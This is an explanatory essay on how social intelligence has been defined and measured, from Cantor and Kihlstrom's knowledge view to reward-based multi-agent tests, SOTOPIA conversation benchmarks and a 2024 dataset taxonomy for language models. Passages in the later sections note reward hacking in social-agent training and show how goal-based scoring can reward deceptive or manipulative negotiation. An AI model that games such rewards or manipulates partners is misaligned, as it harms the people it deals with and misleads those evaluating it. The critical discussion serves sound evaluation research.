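In *Personality and Social Intelligence* (1987), the personality psychologists Nancy Cantor and John Kihlstrom redefined social intelligence as a person's fund of knowledge about the social world. The psychologists who had looked for a social factor disagreed about what they had found, but nearly all of them assumed that some people have more social intelligence than others and that a good enough test would show who. Cantor and Kihlstrom gave up that assumption. On their view, psychologists should ask what social intelligence a person has and how they use it, rather than how much they have.

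"Intelligence" usually means the ability to learn and reason. As Kihlstrom and Cantor point out in their 2000 chapter, it can also mean a body of information, as in the name of the Central Intelligence Agency. A spy agency may have excellent intelligence on one country and almost none on its neighbour, and an average rating would be of little use to a government dealing with either.

### Declarative and procedural knowledge

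Cantor and Kihlstrom divide social knowledge into two kinds. The first, declarative knowledge, is what a person knows to be the case. According to the encyclopedia entry *Intelligence, Social*, it includes abstract concepts, which do not depend on a particular context, and memories of specific events, which do. Suppose a colleague overheard the manager calling the user's talk "interesting". The colleague has concepts of what managers, clients and shy people are like, and may also remember that the manager called somebody else's talk "interesting" in March and asked for a rewrite a week later.

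Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do things. It includes rules for interpreting people, such as suspecting that someone has reservations when they usually praise details but offer only one vague adjective. It also includes skills for acting, such as asking the manager for advice without sounding hurt. Weis and Süß report that Kihlstrom and Cantor think people cannot explicitly teach or recall procedural knowledge. That seems right for the timing of a joke but too strong for some rules of interpretation, since one colleague can warn another about the manager's habits in a sentence.

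The division fits the tactless friend at the dinner, who interpreted the hosts correctly but lacked the skill to leave their quarrel alone. A total score would not show which of these the friend needed to learn.

Social knowledge also includes knowledge of oneself, and people can handle the same threat in different ways. *Anticipatory and Post Hoc Cushioning Strategies* (Norem and Cantor, 1986) describes two strategies for situations where a person might fail. Optimists start with high expectations and reinterpret the situation afterwards if necessary. Defensive pessimists set low expectations beforehand so that failure will hurt their self-esteem less. *Defensive Pessimism, Anxiety, and the Complexity of Evaluating Self-Regulation* (Norem, 2008) adds that defensive pessimists also imagine many possible outcomes while preparing, which can help them manage their anxiety and pursue their goals.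 Someone who hears a defensive pessimist predict disaster before a client meeting might mistake this preparation for poor social confidence.

### The case against ranking

In the opening chapter of *Social Intelligence and Cognitive Assessments of Personality* (1989), Cantor and Kihlstrom argue that social intelligence is specific to domains and tasks, and that people rework it in each important part of their lives. They therefore see "little point in making global comparisons of individuals" and do not want to sort people into types either.

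Cantor and Kihlstrom drew partly on the failure of an earlier idea, cognitive style. In one well-known test, people try to set a rod upright inside a tilted frame. Psychologists called people swayed by the frame "field-dependent" and expected them to conform more in social life. In theory this style was no worse than its opposite, but Cantor and Kihlstrom remark that nobody wants to be labelled field-dependent. Different laboratory measures of cognitive style also did not correlate highly with one another, and the links with social behaviour were hard to replicate.

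They also thought psychologists had repeatedly reduced theories about what people believe to a single number. Julian Rotter, for example, argued that people act on what they expect to happen and how much they value it. He proposed that people differ in how much they generally expect to control events, but he considered expectations about particular situations equally important and thought experience could change both. Later researchers treated the general expectation as a fixed trait, now known as locus of control.

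George Kelly held that each person understands others through a personal set of contrasts, or constructs. Somebody who divides colleagues into loyal and disloyal will hear the manager's "interesting" differently from somebody who divides them into blunt and polite. Here too, several researchers scored people on how complex their systems of constructs were. Cantor and Kihlstrom call this misguided, because what matters in Kelly's theory is which constructs a person uses. The number of constructs would not show that one listener took the word as a possible sign of disloyalty and the other as a possible sign of politeness.

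These examples show that a score can leave out the most informative part of a theory, but not that an overall score is impossible. Suppose researchers rate people's behaviour in ten social settings, and the ratings in any two settings correlate at only 0.1. A rating in one setting would predict very little about behaviour in another, much as Cantor and Kihlstrom would expect. Even so, people's averages over the ten settings would correlate with their averages over ten other settings of the same kind at (10 × 0.1) ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 0.53. If the settings correlated at 0.3, the figure would be 0.81, high enough for a rough ranking.

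Ranking people by social intelligence therefore makes sense only to the extent that their behaviour correlates across settings. Cantor and Kihlstrom's evidence from cognitive styles is only indirectly relevant, because those tests involved rods and hidden figures rather than social interaction.

### Judging success by life tasks

Cantor and Kihlstrom also avoid ranking because they think psychologists should judge a way of thinking by the individual's own goals, not by the standards of the surrounding culture. This reason would hold even if the correlations were high. These goals are mostly "life tasks", the problems people see themselves as working on at a given stage of life. University students, for example, often want to manage away from home, find intimacy and settle on a career. People of the same age in the same setting tend to share such tasks but give them different weight and meaning.

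*Personal construal of life tasks* (1990) followed students through the move to college. Students who were absorbed in being on their own, away from their families, also saw academic work as especially important. They did well academically but felt more stress and less satisfaction about their work than other students. Grades alone would not have shown this difference. The finding doesn't show that being absorbed in independence caused the stress, because students who were already anxious may have been more likely to worry about independence.

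Cantor, Norem and colleagues (1991) studied 54 women in a college sorority, sampling their experiences during daily life. The more important a woman considered a life task, the more often she saw everyday events as relevant to it. The women were also more emotionally involved in events they considered highly relevant. This is reasonable evidence that life tasks influence what people notice and care about. Whether psychologists should use life tasks as the standard of social intelligence is a question of values, which researchers could not answer with such a study.

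Life tasks would at least help researchers judge whether a social interaction succeeded. Wild and colleagues observe that answers on an intelligence test can be right or wrong, but that few social interactions can be classified so simply, and that researchers have few ways to decide what counts as success. If researchers know what somebody was trying to do, they can check whether it happened. A guest who wanted to leave a party early without offending anyone has succeeded if the hosts are still friendly the next day, even if a rater thought the guest unsociable.

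However, the check can't rely only on the person's own opinion. A man who wants to be a supportive friend may believe his blunt advice is helping when his friends have started to avoid him. He is then failing at his own goal. Researchers could let him set the goal and ask his friends whether he is reaching it.

The swindler who befriended a widower to get at his savings is a harder case. The swindler knows a great deal about lonely people and succeeds at his own task, so Cantor and Kihlstrom's standard gives no reason to rate him lower. Robert Wyer and Thomas Srull, who edited the 1989 volume, printed eleven replies to the chapter, including Jonathan Baron's "Why a Theory of Social Intelligence Needs a Theory of Character". The swindler is a good example of that need, and Thorndike's phrase "act wisely" at least left room to exclude him.

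### What the definition gives up

Cantor and Kihlstrom's definition doesn't predict the separate social factor that researchers had long searched for. If people learn about offices, families and funerals separately, tests of that knowledge need not correlate strongly. The definition is also consistent with the overlap with IQ that counted against Hunt's test, since people who learn quickly will tend to pick up more social knowledge too.

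Researchers could still test this definition, even though it avoids the predictions that failed. If it is right, knowledge of a particular setting should predict people's performance there better than general intelligence does, and training for one setting should help much less in others. If training helped equally everywhere, that would suggest a general ability.

Researchers also return to comparing people as soon as they try to measure the knowledge. Cervone's psychology textbook illustrates the theory with two hypothetical people, and describes the one with fewer strategies for preparing for exams and coping with stress as "less socially intelligent". Cantor and Kihlstrom's argument against global comparisons still allows this kind of ranking within one task. But the example also shows how broad the definition is, since most people would not consider exam preparation a social skill.

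In a 2002 study described by Weis and Süß, Lee and colleagues tried to allow for the idea that social problems rarely have a single correct answer. They asked participants to describe somebody who fitted a role, such as a friend of the same sex, and to describe well-known people, including Oprah Winfrey, from photographs. They counted the different characteristics each participant mentioned. The results separated social knowledge from general creativity, although the two were positively correlated. But with this method a mistaken description can score as highly as a perceptive one, and the method resembles the complexity scoring that Cantor and Kihlstrom had criticised in research on Kelly's theory.

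Some comparisons are hard to avoid. In *The Cambridge Handbook of Intelligence*, Kihlstrom and Cantor propose a "knowledge view" in place of the usual ability view, but accept that assessing social intelligence is important when evaluating intellectual disability and the autistic spectrum. A clinician deciding whether someone needs support must compare them with other people, or at least with what daily life demands. A description of the person's own goals would help plan the support but could not determine who should get it.

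The definition may also leave out part of what people mean by "intelligence". The guest at the unfamiliar funeral knew almost nothing about the ceremony but coped by copying the other mourners. Cantor and Kihlstrom could reply that "when unsure, copy the others" is itself procedural knowledge. But a rule that works at funerals, in courtrooms and at a new job is very general, and someone who has many such rules and knows when to apply them has something much like an ability. This is also why Weis and Süß could include social knowledge as one of five facets of social intelligence without accepting that it is the whole.

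### An inventory for a language system

Cantor and Kihlstrom were writing about people, so applying their definition to language systems is an extrapolation. It would suggest replacing a system's overall social score with an inventory of what the system knows, and judging how it uses that knowledge by what the user is trying to do. For the message about the talk, the inventory might look like this:

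| Kind of knowledge | A colleague who knows the manager | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Managers sometimes soften criticism, and clients want different things from colleagues | Much the same, learned from text |
| Specific memories | The manager said "interesting" in March and then asked for a rewrite | None of this manager, unless the user has described earlier incidents |
| Rules for interpretation | From this manager, vague praise is a warning | Vague praise may hide criticism, depending on how the manager usually talks |
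| Skills for acting | Asks the manager about it lightly over coffee | Raises the doubt without asserting it, and suggests a question for the manager |

The chatbot mainly lacks specific memories, and it could partly make up for this by asking the user how this manager normally gives praise.

Separating declarative from procedural knowledge also suggests a simple test. A researcher could ask a model what a manager might mean by calling a talk "interesting", then send it the user's message in a fresh conversation. A model that explains the possible criticism in the first conversation but simply approves the slides in the second has the concept but fails to use it. Multiple-choice questions about the remark would not detect this failure.

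The best reply depends on the user's aims. If the user mostly wants to avoid embarrassment in front of the client, the chatbot should suggest checking with the manager first. If the slides are due in ten minutes, it would do better to suggest one quick improvement and let the user send them. The message doesn't show which situation applies, so a researcher judging the reply would have to ask users about their aims beforehand and find out later how things went. This would be far slower than running a benchmark.

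A leaderboard orders models by their total scores, which hides such differences. Suppose one model handles 80 per cent of workplace problems well and 50 per cent of conversations about grief, while a second handles 60 and 65 per cent. If two thirds of the test cases are about work and the rest are about grief, the first model wins by 70 to 62. If two thirds are about grief, the second wins by 63 to 60. Someone choosing a model for a bereavement service should ignore both totals and compare the models' results on grief, because that is the knowledge the job requires.

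Judging a system by the user's aims is also risky, because people sometimes want things that are bad for them. The user with the slides may want to hear that the talk was a triumph. Life tasks help here because they are longer-term than the wish of the moment. Someone trying to build a career is better served by a tactful warning than by flattery, and would probably agree after the client meeting. Life tasks do not help when the user is the swindler, asking how to win a lonely man's trust. Judged by the swindler's aims, the best chatbot would be the one that helped most with the fraud, so whoever builds the system has to set limits that do not depend on what its users want.

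## Definitions by results: reward among other agents and goals in simulated conversations

It is often easier to check whether people got what they wanted than what they knew or understood. Cantor and Kihlstrom judged each person by that person's own goals but did not want to rank people. Computer scientists have since used results to rank agents, first with a formula for any kind of agent and later with language models that play characters in conversation.

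### A formula for people, animals and machines

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014) objected in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* that older definitions of social intelligence, such as Thorndike's, rely on terms that themselves need defining, so they don't lead to a clear way of measuring it. They also remarked that psychologists seldom use the most direct test, which is to put someone among other people and see how well that person deals with them.

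Their definition depends on reward, a number that an agent receives at each step, such as points in a game or food for an animal. Competitive social intelligence is the ability to perform best when other agents compete for the same rewards. Cooperative social intelligence is the same ability when other agents share the rewards. Agents are on the same team if they always receive identical rewards. A footballer needs both kinds of social intelligence, since teammates win or lose together while the other side wants the opposite result.

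A single formula covers both:

Υ(π, Π, w_L, M, w_M, w_S) = Σ_μ w_M(μ) Σ_i w_S(i, μ) Σ_l w_L(l) R_i(μ[l ← π])

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Υ | The agent's social intelligence | The final score |
| π | The agent under test | A blamer or a copier |
| Π | The other agents it may meet | Trusters and copiers |
| M and μ | The set of environments, and one environment from it | One game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma |
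| i | The position, or slot, that the agent takes | First or second prisoner |
| l | A line-up of agents for the remaining slots | One partner |
| w_M, w_S and w_L | How much each environment, slot and line-up counts | 1 for the game, ½ for each slot, and each kind of partner's share of the population |
| R_i(μ[l ← π]) | The average reward to expect when π takes slot i and line-up l fills the rest | The blamer's or copier's average over many rounds |

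We put the agent in every position of every environment with every possible set of companions, record its average reward each time, and take a weighted average of the results.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two prisoners separately, and each can keep quiet or blame the other. On a scale from −1 to 1, each gets 0.33 if both keep quiet and −0.33 if they blame each other. If only one blames the other, that prisoner gets 1 and the other gets −1. They play many rounds and can see each other's earlier moves.

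Suppose we test a blamer, which always blames, and a copier, which keeps quiet in the first round and then repeats its partner's last move. Their partners are either trusters, which always keep quiet, or copiers. Against a truster, the blamer averages 1. Against a copier, it gets 1 in the first round and −0.33 in every later round, so its average approaches −0.33 over a long game. The copier averages 0.33 with either partner, because neither player blames first.

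| Agent | 90% trusters, 10% copiers | 10% trusters, 90% copiers |
|---|---|---|
| Blamer | 0.87 | −0.20 |
| Copier | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The blamer's first score is (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −0.33) = 0.87. The blamer outscores the copier whenever more than half of the partners are trusters and scores lower whenever fewer than half are, although neither agent changes its rules between the two populations.

This is why Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call social intelligence relative. An agent has no score until somebody specifies which other agents it will meet and in which environments. For example, the swindler who befriended a widower to get at his savings would do much worse among retired fraud investigators.

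They also separate social intelligence from being sociable. A generous, outgoing agent that earns little is sociable but, on their definition, not socially intelligent. Among trusters, the blamer therefore counts as the more socially intelligent of the two agents.

Choosing the partners is a further problem, because creating demanding social situations requires partners who are already socially intelligent, and a researcher has to measure that somehow. In 2011, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had proposed starting with any collection of agents and repeatedly giving more weight to those that do well.

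### What a good test environment needs

The blamer earned its reward of 0.87 without paying attention to any other agent, which suggests that the environment is a poor test of social intelligence. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo stress that putting several agents together does not make a situation social. They imagine two agents in separate mazes, where each agent receives the average of both results. Their rewards are therefore identical, but neither agent can influence what the other does.

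They therefore want environments in which the other agents present affect both how an agent acts and what rewards it gets. They check whether two slots' rewards rise together, as teammates' rewards do, or one falls when the other rises.

Agents should also benefit from anticipating others. To estimate this benefit in competition, the researchers take an agent's average reward against a particular opponent, subtract its average reward against one that moves at random, and halve the difference. They call this a simplified approach, and it is crude enough to credit the blamer, which never anticipates anything. The blamer averages 1 against a truster and 0.33 against a random player, so its estimated benefit from anticipation is (1 − 0.33) ÷ 2, or about 0.33.

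Other requirements are more practical. The environment should distinguish between agents and put them in a consistent order, which is impossible if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Rewards need upper and lower limits. Results should be repeatable without taking too long, and ideally the slot an agent takes should not matter. Most importantly, the test should be valid, which means it is broad enough that an agent can't succeed with one specialised trick and specific enough that success doesn't depend on unrelated skills.

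The researchers examined five well-known environments and judged none of them valid:

- In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The game is purely competitive, and a player who chooses at random gets the same average result against any opponent, however clever.
- The prisoner's dilemma allows some cooperation but has no teams of two or more.
- In Pac-Man and a pursuit game with three predators and one prey, the pursuers have an enormous advantage once they coordinate well, so the games cannot distinguish between very able agents.
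- Robot football involves both competition and teamwork, but players also have to predict where the ball will go.

Robot football has much the same fault as Hunt's test, because its results depend partly on ball skills, as Hunt's depended partly on vocabulary. The formula is precise, but the paper does not supply suitable environments, agents and weights, which a researcher would need to use it. The formula also gives no special place to language, because of a concern that any particular means of communication would make a test less universal.

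### Private goals in SOTOPIA

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *SOTOPIA*, made the opposite choice and built their test around conversation. An episode of SOTOPIA works as follows:

1. The program picks a scenario that both sides know about. For example, somebody is selling an antique chair for $100 and somebody else is interested.
2. It picks two characters whose relationship suits the scenario. Each has an occupation, a personality, values and a secret. Friends can see everything in each other's profiles except the secrets, while strangers see nothing.
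3. Each character gets a private goal. The buyer wants to pay $80 and the seller wants to get $90.
4. Two players, who may be models or people, take turns. On each turn they can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave, all in the form of text.
5. The episode ends when somebody leaves or after 20 turns.
6. GPT-4 or human raters score each character on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | What it measures |
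|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved the private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behaviour was natural and fitted the character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the character learned something new and important |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the episode helped or harmed the relationship and the character's reputation |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Short-term and long-term gains and losses |
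| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether the character kept private what they wanted to hide |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether the character broke norms or laws |

Characters can only lose points for revealing secrets or breaking social rules, because Zhou and colleagues regard keeping both as the minimum expected. The overall score is the unweighted average of the seven scores.

The researchers combined each of 90 scenarios with five pairs of characters, making 450 tasks. They tested four models, all since overtaken. GPT-4 averaged 7.62 for goals, GPT-3.5 6.45, Llama-2-70b-chat 5.38 and MPT-30b-chat 4.10. Llama 2 had matched or beaten GPT-3.5 on several static benchmarks, but in conversation it often lost track of its character or failed to respond to what its partner had said. In one episode, GPT-4 and Llama 2 had to find out whether they had a friend in common, and both failed because Llama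 2 repeatedly failed to answer GPT-4's question. Weak partners generally lowered other models' scores, much as the blamer's scores changed when it was placed in a different population.

Zhou and colleagues also had people play 20 hard tasks with either GPT-4 or one another, without telling them which. People averaged 5.95 for goals with GPT-4 and 6.15 with other people, while GPT-4 averaged 4.85 with people. The other dimensions showed no significant difference. People used 16.8 words per turn, compared with 45.5 for GPT-4.

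Part of the gap came from bargaining. As a buyer with a target price of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened at $454, so any haggling pushed the price above its target. People opened at $400 and often settled for less than $454.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because the researchers picked the 20 tasks that were hardest for GPT-4. If they had picked the 20 hardest for people, the gap might have been smaller or reversed. A higher goal score also may not always reflect greater social intelligence. When two characters had to agree on music, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each choose a few songs, while people tended to hold out for their own choice. The goal score favours holding out, but a friend might well prefer GPT-4's suggestion.

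### Training models to score higher

Researchers soon began to train models on the scores. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used GPT-4's ratings as a training signal. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) called SOTOPIA the field's most authoritative benchmark.

A score for a whole conversation does not show which remarks helped. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to read each finished conversation and rate every remark's contribution from 0 to 1, then multiplied each rating by the final score. In a conversation that scored 9, a remark rated 0.5 would receive 4.5. The study rewarded a small, 7-billion-parameter model for goals, relationships and knowledge together. On the hard tasks, with GPT-4o as its partner, the model averaged 7.17 for goals, slightly more than GPT-4o's own 6.97.

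When the rater saw only the conversation up to each remark, and not what followed, training brought no improvement over imitating GPT-4o's conversations. This fits the idea that a remark's social value depends on how the other person takes it.

Rewarding a model only for good relationships raised its goal score to 7.24, about as high as rewarding it only for goals (7.21). Rewarding goals, relationships and knowledge together raised it to 7.81, although the score from human raters rose only from 5.80 to 5.89. Being pleasant therefore seems to be an effective way to reach one's goals in these tasks, and a model could learn this without coming to care about its partner.

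*SAVOIR* (2026) assigns credit to remarks using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each contribution adds over every possible order of the contributions. Suppose a conversation would score 4 without a compliment or a concession, 5 with only the compliment, 7 with only the concession, and 10 with both. The compliment adds 1 if we count it first and 3 if we count it second, so it gets 2 points of credit. The concession adds 3 or 5, so it gets 4. The two credits add up to the full gain of 6.

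Opposed goals complicate training in another way. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Model, All Roles* that a buyer and a seller often can't both succeed, so if one model plays both, its average score may not rise even with perfect training. They trained a model by having it play every role, then compared it with its untrained version over 100 conversations. The trained model beat the untrained version by a wider margin than a model trained with Yu and colleagues' method did. It improved especially in seeking compromise, which the training did not directly reward. The researchers also encountered reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the task.

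In one of their examples of social skill, a character suggests fried chicken tonight to a health-conscious friend and promises a trip to a salad bar tomorrow. The episode ends before the next day, so the score cannot depend on whether the character keeps the promise.

### How far the scores depend on the set-up

Researchers try to control for the choice of partner. In its main experiments, *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) used GPT-4o as the standard partner and ran every task twice to balance who spoke first. Yu and colleagues tried five partners and five judges, and their model still outperformed the methods they compared it with. Rankings may therefore be more stable than scores, although the blamer and the copier show that rankings can also reverse.

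Goal scores for the same method can vary widely between papers. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) weighs success against the length of conversations, and in its set-up the Sotopia-RL method scored 3.00 for goals on the hard tasks, compared with 7.17 in the original paper. That difference is far bigger than any Yu and colleagues found between two models with GPT-4o as the partner. Goal scores from different papers therefore cannot be ranked directly against each other.

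Goal scores have nevertheless risen considerably since 2023. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved them without further training. Many models can call software tools and use the results to plan their next step. The researchers presented conversation in the same format, so that each remark was a tool call and the partner's reply was its result. The model also kept its private reasoning from earlier turns, which it would otherwise have lost. On the hard tasks, Qwen3.8-Flash's goal score rose from 8.19 to 8.66 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 8.09 to 8.41.

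Both models also bargained more like the people in the 2023 study. When they had to buy an item for about $14, their first offer was below that in 10 of 30 conversations, compared with 2 of 30 when they reasoned in the ordinary way. They bought the item in all 10 of those conversations, for $14.50 to $16, but withdrew in both of the conversations where they had opened low with ordinary reasoning. Chen and colleagues chose this task because their method had worked well on it, so the counts illustrate the change in behaviour but don't show how common it is.

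These scores are well above the 6.15 that people achieved in 2023. But the test conditions have changed since then, so a direct comparison would require people to do the same tasks with the same partners and judge.

### Whether a successful manipulator counts

With definitions by results, researchers don't have to argue about what it means to act "wisely". Once they have fixed the partners, tasks and rewards, they can all calculate the same score. But in making those choices, they can settle the moral question without discussing it.

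Suppose the swindle is a game in which the swindler gains 1 and the widower loses 1. If they are opponents, the swindler gets the maximum score for competitive social intelligence. If they are on the same team and each gets the average of the two results, the swindler scores 0. The formula allows either arrangement, so whoever assigns the teams decides whether cheating is rewarded. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also acknowledge that their list of properties does not show whether agents mislead their opponents.

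Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can help an agent get a better outcome in a SOTOPIA negotiation. If only goals were scored, the agent would get full credit for that outcome. The other dimensions partly guard against this, because the relationship score falls if the partner feels cheated, and fraud can lower the social rules score by up to 10 points.

This protection is incomplete, partly because averaging lets high scores offset a very low one. Suppose the swindler scores 10 for the goal, 9 for believability, 5 for knowledge, 3 for the relationship, 5 for financial benefits, 0 for secrets and −8 for social rules, for an average of 3.4. An honest adviser who fails to make a sale might score 3, 9, 5, 3, 0, 0 and 0 in the same order, for an average of 2.9. The swindler scores higher despite a heavy penalty for fraud. A researcher could prevent this by setting a minimum score for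 social rules and failing any character below it.

The swindler's relationship score is positive because the widower enjoys the visits and the episode ends before he learns his shares are worthless. The judge must also detect the fraud to penalize it, and in 2023 GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.71 for goals but only 0.33 for social rules.

In practice, researchers often give the protective dimensions less attention. *SAVOIR* treats goal completion as the primary measure, and Yu and colleagues' final training reward leaves out social rules. Outside SOTOPIA, Chen and colleagues also tested persuasion by having models ask simulated people to give part of a $2 payment to charity. With their method, the average donation Qwen obtained rose from $0.68 to $0.76. The amount donated is a clear measure of success, but it doesn't show whether the model persuaded people honestly or made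 them feel guilty.

SOTOPIA also gives each model a goal of its own, which suits a negotiator better than an assistant. A chatbot that receives the message about the manager's "interesting" comment has no stake in the slides and succeeds if the user does. A suitable episode would therefore hide the manager's real opinion from the chatbot, have a second model play the user, and score the chatbot by how well the client meeting went.

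Chen and colleagues' test of emotional support comes closer to this, because the model has to help a simulated person in distress. In 18 conversations from three scenarios, again chosen because the method had helped, models using it drew out new information with a well-aimed question 13 times, compared with twice under ordinary reasoning. In 7 of the 18, they used what they learned to give concrete help in their next reply, which models using ordinary reasoning never did. Across all 331 simulated people, however, an automatic rater gave the two models overall scores of only 1.90 and 1.92 out of 4.

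## Three kinds of social intelligence proposed for language systems in 2024

SOTOPIA scores the results of a conversation, whereas Li and colleagues started in 2024 from the abilities behind such results. They argued that AI lacked a "precise yet holistic definition" of social intelligence. In response, they listed the abilities it requires, sorted 480 existing datasets by the ability each one tests, and ran three language models on a sample of the datasets.

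### The three parts

Li and colleagues divide social intelligence as follows:

- Cognitive intelligence is the use of verbal and nonverbal cues to understand other people's mental states, namely their intents, beliefs and emotions.
- Situational intelligence is awareness of the social context and of how it affects understanding and behaviour. The context consists of the social event, social and moral norms, culture, and facts about the speakers.
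- Behavioural intelligence is skill at communicating and acting in ways that achieve social goals. It covers sharing information, influencing people, and maintaining relationships through open-ended conversation.

Thorndike and Vernon had also included a cognitive and a behavioural side. The situational part is new as a separate item, although Vernon's "knowledge of social matters" covers some of it. The situational part also overlaps heavily with the social factors of language that Hovy and Yang listed in 2021. Yang worked on both the 2021 and 2024 papers.

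For the user who asks whether to send a client the slides from a talk that a manager called "interesting", the division might look like this:

| Part | Subcategory | What a chatbot has to work out or do |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Intent | The manager may have been hinting at a criticism |
| Cognitive | Belief | The user seems unsure whether the talk went well |
| Cognitive | Emotion | The user is probably nervous about the client |
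| Situational | Social event | A manager has given feedback, and a client may soon see the same slides |
| Situational | Norms | Managers often soften criticism of people who work for them |
| Situational | Culture | Where people leave a lot unsaid, faint praise is a stronger warning |
| Situational | Speaker information | The manager has power over the user |
| Behavioural | Information sharing | Explain that the word could be praise or criticism |
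| Behavioural | Social influence | Persuade the user to check with the manager first |
| Behavioural | Relationships | Raise the doubt without making the user feel foolish |

A list like this helps diagnose a bad reply. A chatbot that simply approves the slides may have missed the hint, may not know how managers talk, or may have noticed the problem but not mentioned it.

The parts are hard to separate in practice, though. The chatbot can detect a possible criticism only by using information about how managers give feedback, so its cognitive intelligence depends on its situational intelligence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the three parts are not mutually exclusive and influence one another, and that a single static dataset may not be able to capture them.

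### Sorting 480 datasets

To find the datasets, Li and colleagues searched papers from January 2001 to October 2023 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. They kept papers whose titles and abstracts contained both a word about datasets, such as "corpus" or "benchmark", and a word about social intelligence, such as "emotion", "stance", "norm" or "persuasion". They then removed irrelevant papers by hand, which left 480.

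Two of the researchers labelled each paper by its main focus. For example, they labelled a dataset of live conversations cognitive rather than behavioural if it was collected only to train systems to recognise intents.

They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two people each label 60 of 100 papers as cognitive. If each picked their 60 at random, they would still agree on about (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 52 per cent. If they agree on 93 per cent, that is 41 of the possible 48 percentage points above chance, so kappa is 41/48, or about 0.85. Li and colleagues report 0.86 for cognitive intelligence, 0.80 for situational and 0.87 for behavioural.

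These figures are high, so the definitions are precise enough for sorting papers. But the people who sorted the papers had helped write the definitions, and outsiders might agree less. They were also judging only what a paper was about, so their agreement that a dataset is about intents doesn't show whether a system answers its questions by understanding intents or by spotting telltale words.

| Main focus | Share of datasets | Approximate number |
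|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 64.2% | 308 |
| Behavioural | 22.7% | 109 |
| Situational | 3.8% | 18 |
| More than one part | 9.4% | 45 |

### What the imbalance means

Researchers have mostly collected texts and asked what somebody felt, thought or wanted, probably largely because this is convenient. An annotator can label the emotion in a tweet from the tweet alone, but needs a conversation to judge a reply and a description of the setting to judge whether somebody broke a norm. In line with this, cognitive datasets were more often static than interactive, which was not true of the other two kinds. Only 18.4 per cent of the interactive datasets involved more than two people.

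The exact shares depend on the search words used to find papers, and Li and colleagues recommend reading the figures only as a comparison within language research. Labelling papers by their main focus also hides any situational knowledge that a dataset requires incidentally. But even if all 45 mixed datasets had a situational component, only 63 of the 480, or 13 per cent, would test situational intelligence at all. Most of the purely situational datasets are about who the speakers are, and very few are about norms or moral values.

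Language models may still know a lot about norms, because they learn mostly from general text, and novels and advice columns are full of people being criticized for breaking social rules. The imbalance matters more for testing. A score averaged over all 480 datasets would give cognitive tests about 17 times the weight of situational ones, so a model that was very bad at norms could still score very well.

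Of the datasets, 62.5 per cent use English, and 97.9 per cent do not specify whose culture they represent. If the annotators were from Ohio, a system may therefore lose marks for reading a remark the way people in Osaka would, and nobody could tell from the score that this was the reason.

### How models did in the original tests

Li and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 2 and a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, all long since surpassed by newer models. They chose 18 datasets, generally pairing an easier and a harder one for the same ability, and drew 100 to 150 examples from each. The models got instructions but no solved examples. For comparison, three paid online workers answered each question.

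The researchers report F1 scores for the twelve datasets that have right answers. In the simplest case, F1 combines two percentages. Suppose 40 of 100 messages are sarcastic, and a system flags 50 messages, 30 of them correctly. Then 60 per cent of the messages it flags are sarcastic, and it finds 75 per cent of the sarcastic ones. F1 is twice the product of these figures divided by their sum, or (2 × 0.60 × 0.75) ÷ 1.35 = 0.67, usually written as 67.

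| Dataset | Task | Average worker | Best worker score | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | Sort requests to a voice assistant by intent | 82.5 | 97.5 | 95.0 |
| iSarcasm | Recognise intended sarcasm | 64.8 | 90.9 | 67.3 |
| SemEval 2016 | Identify views on abortion | 54.4 | 84.2 | 76.7 |
| WTWT | Identify views on company mergers | 61.4 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
| SemEval 2018 | Choose among 11 emotions | 78.9 | 83.2 | 80.9 |
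| GoEmotions | Choose among 28 emotions | 90.9 | 93.1 | 90.2 |
| SocialIQa | Answer questions about a described situation | 55.8 | 80.0 | 70.8 |
| CICERO | Answer questions about a dialogue | 77.2 | 85.3 | 86.7 |
| NormBank | Judge whether behaviour suits a setting | 52.2 | 71.7 | 60.8 |
| MoralExceptQA | Judge when breaking a rule is acceptable | 44.8 | 93.2 | 50.0 |
| COBRACORPUS | Judge whether a remark is offensive in context | 73.6 | 95.0 | 89.2 |
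| CulturalNLI | Judge what follows from a statement in a given culture | 52.1 | 72.3 | 65.0 |

GPT-4 scored 95.0 when people meant what they said and 67.3 when they might have meant the opposite. The manager's "interesting" is closer to the second case. But the workers' average also fell, from 82.5 to 64.8, so some of the drop comes from the difficulty of recognising sarcasm in a short written text. The researchers who built iSarcasm asked people whether they had meant their own messages sarcastically. Like Weis's scoring, this relies on the person's own account, so a reader can lose marks for a reasonable but wrong interpretation.

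With 100 to 150 examples, chance can move a score near 67 by about 8 points in either direction. GPT-4's 2.5-point lead over the average worker on sarcasm could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between 95.0 and 67.3 is far too large for chance to explain.

The best worker scores are hard to interpret, and the one for MoralExceptQA is a poor measure of performance on that dataset. The three workers averaged 44.8 on it, and the best score was 93.2. If one worker scored 93.2, the other two averaged about 21, well below the 50 expected from guessing between two answers. If "best" instead means the best of the three answers to each question, three people who guessed would get about 88 per cent right.

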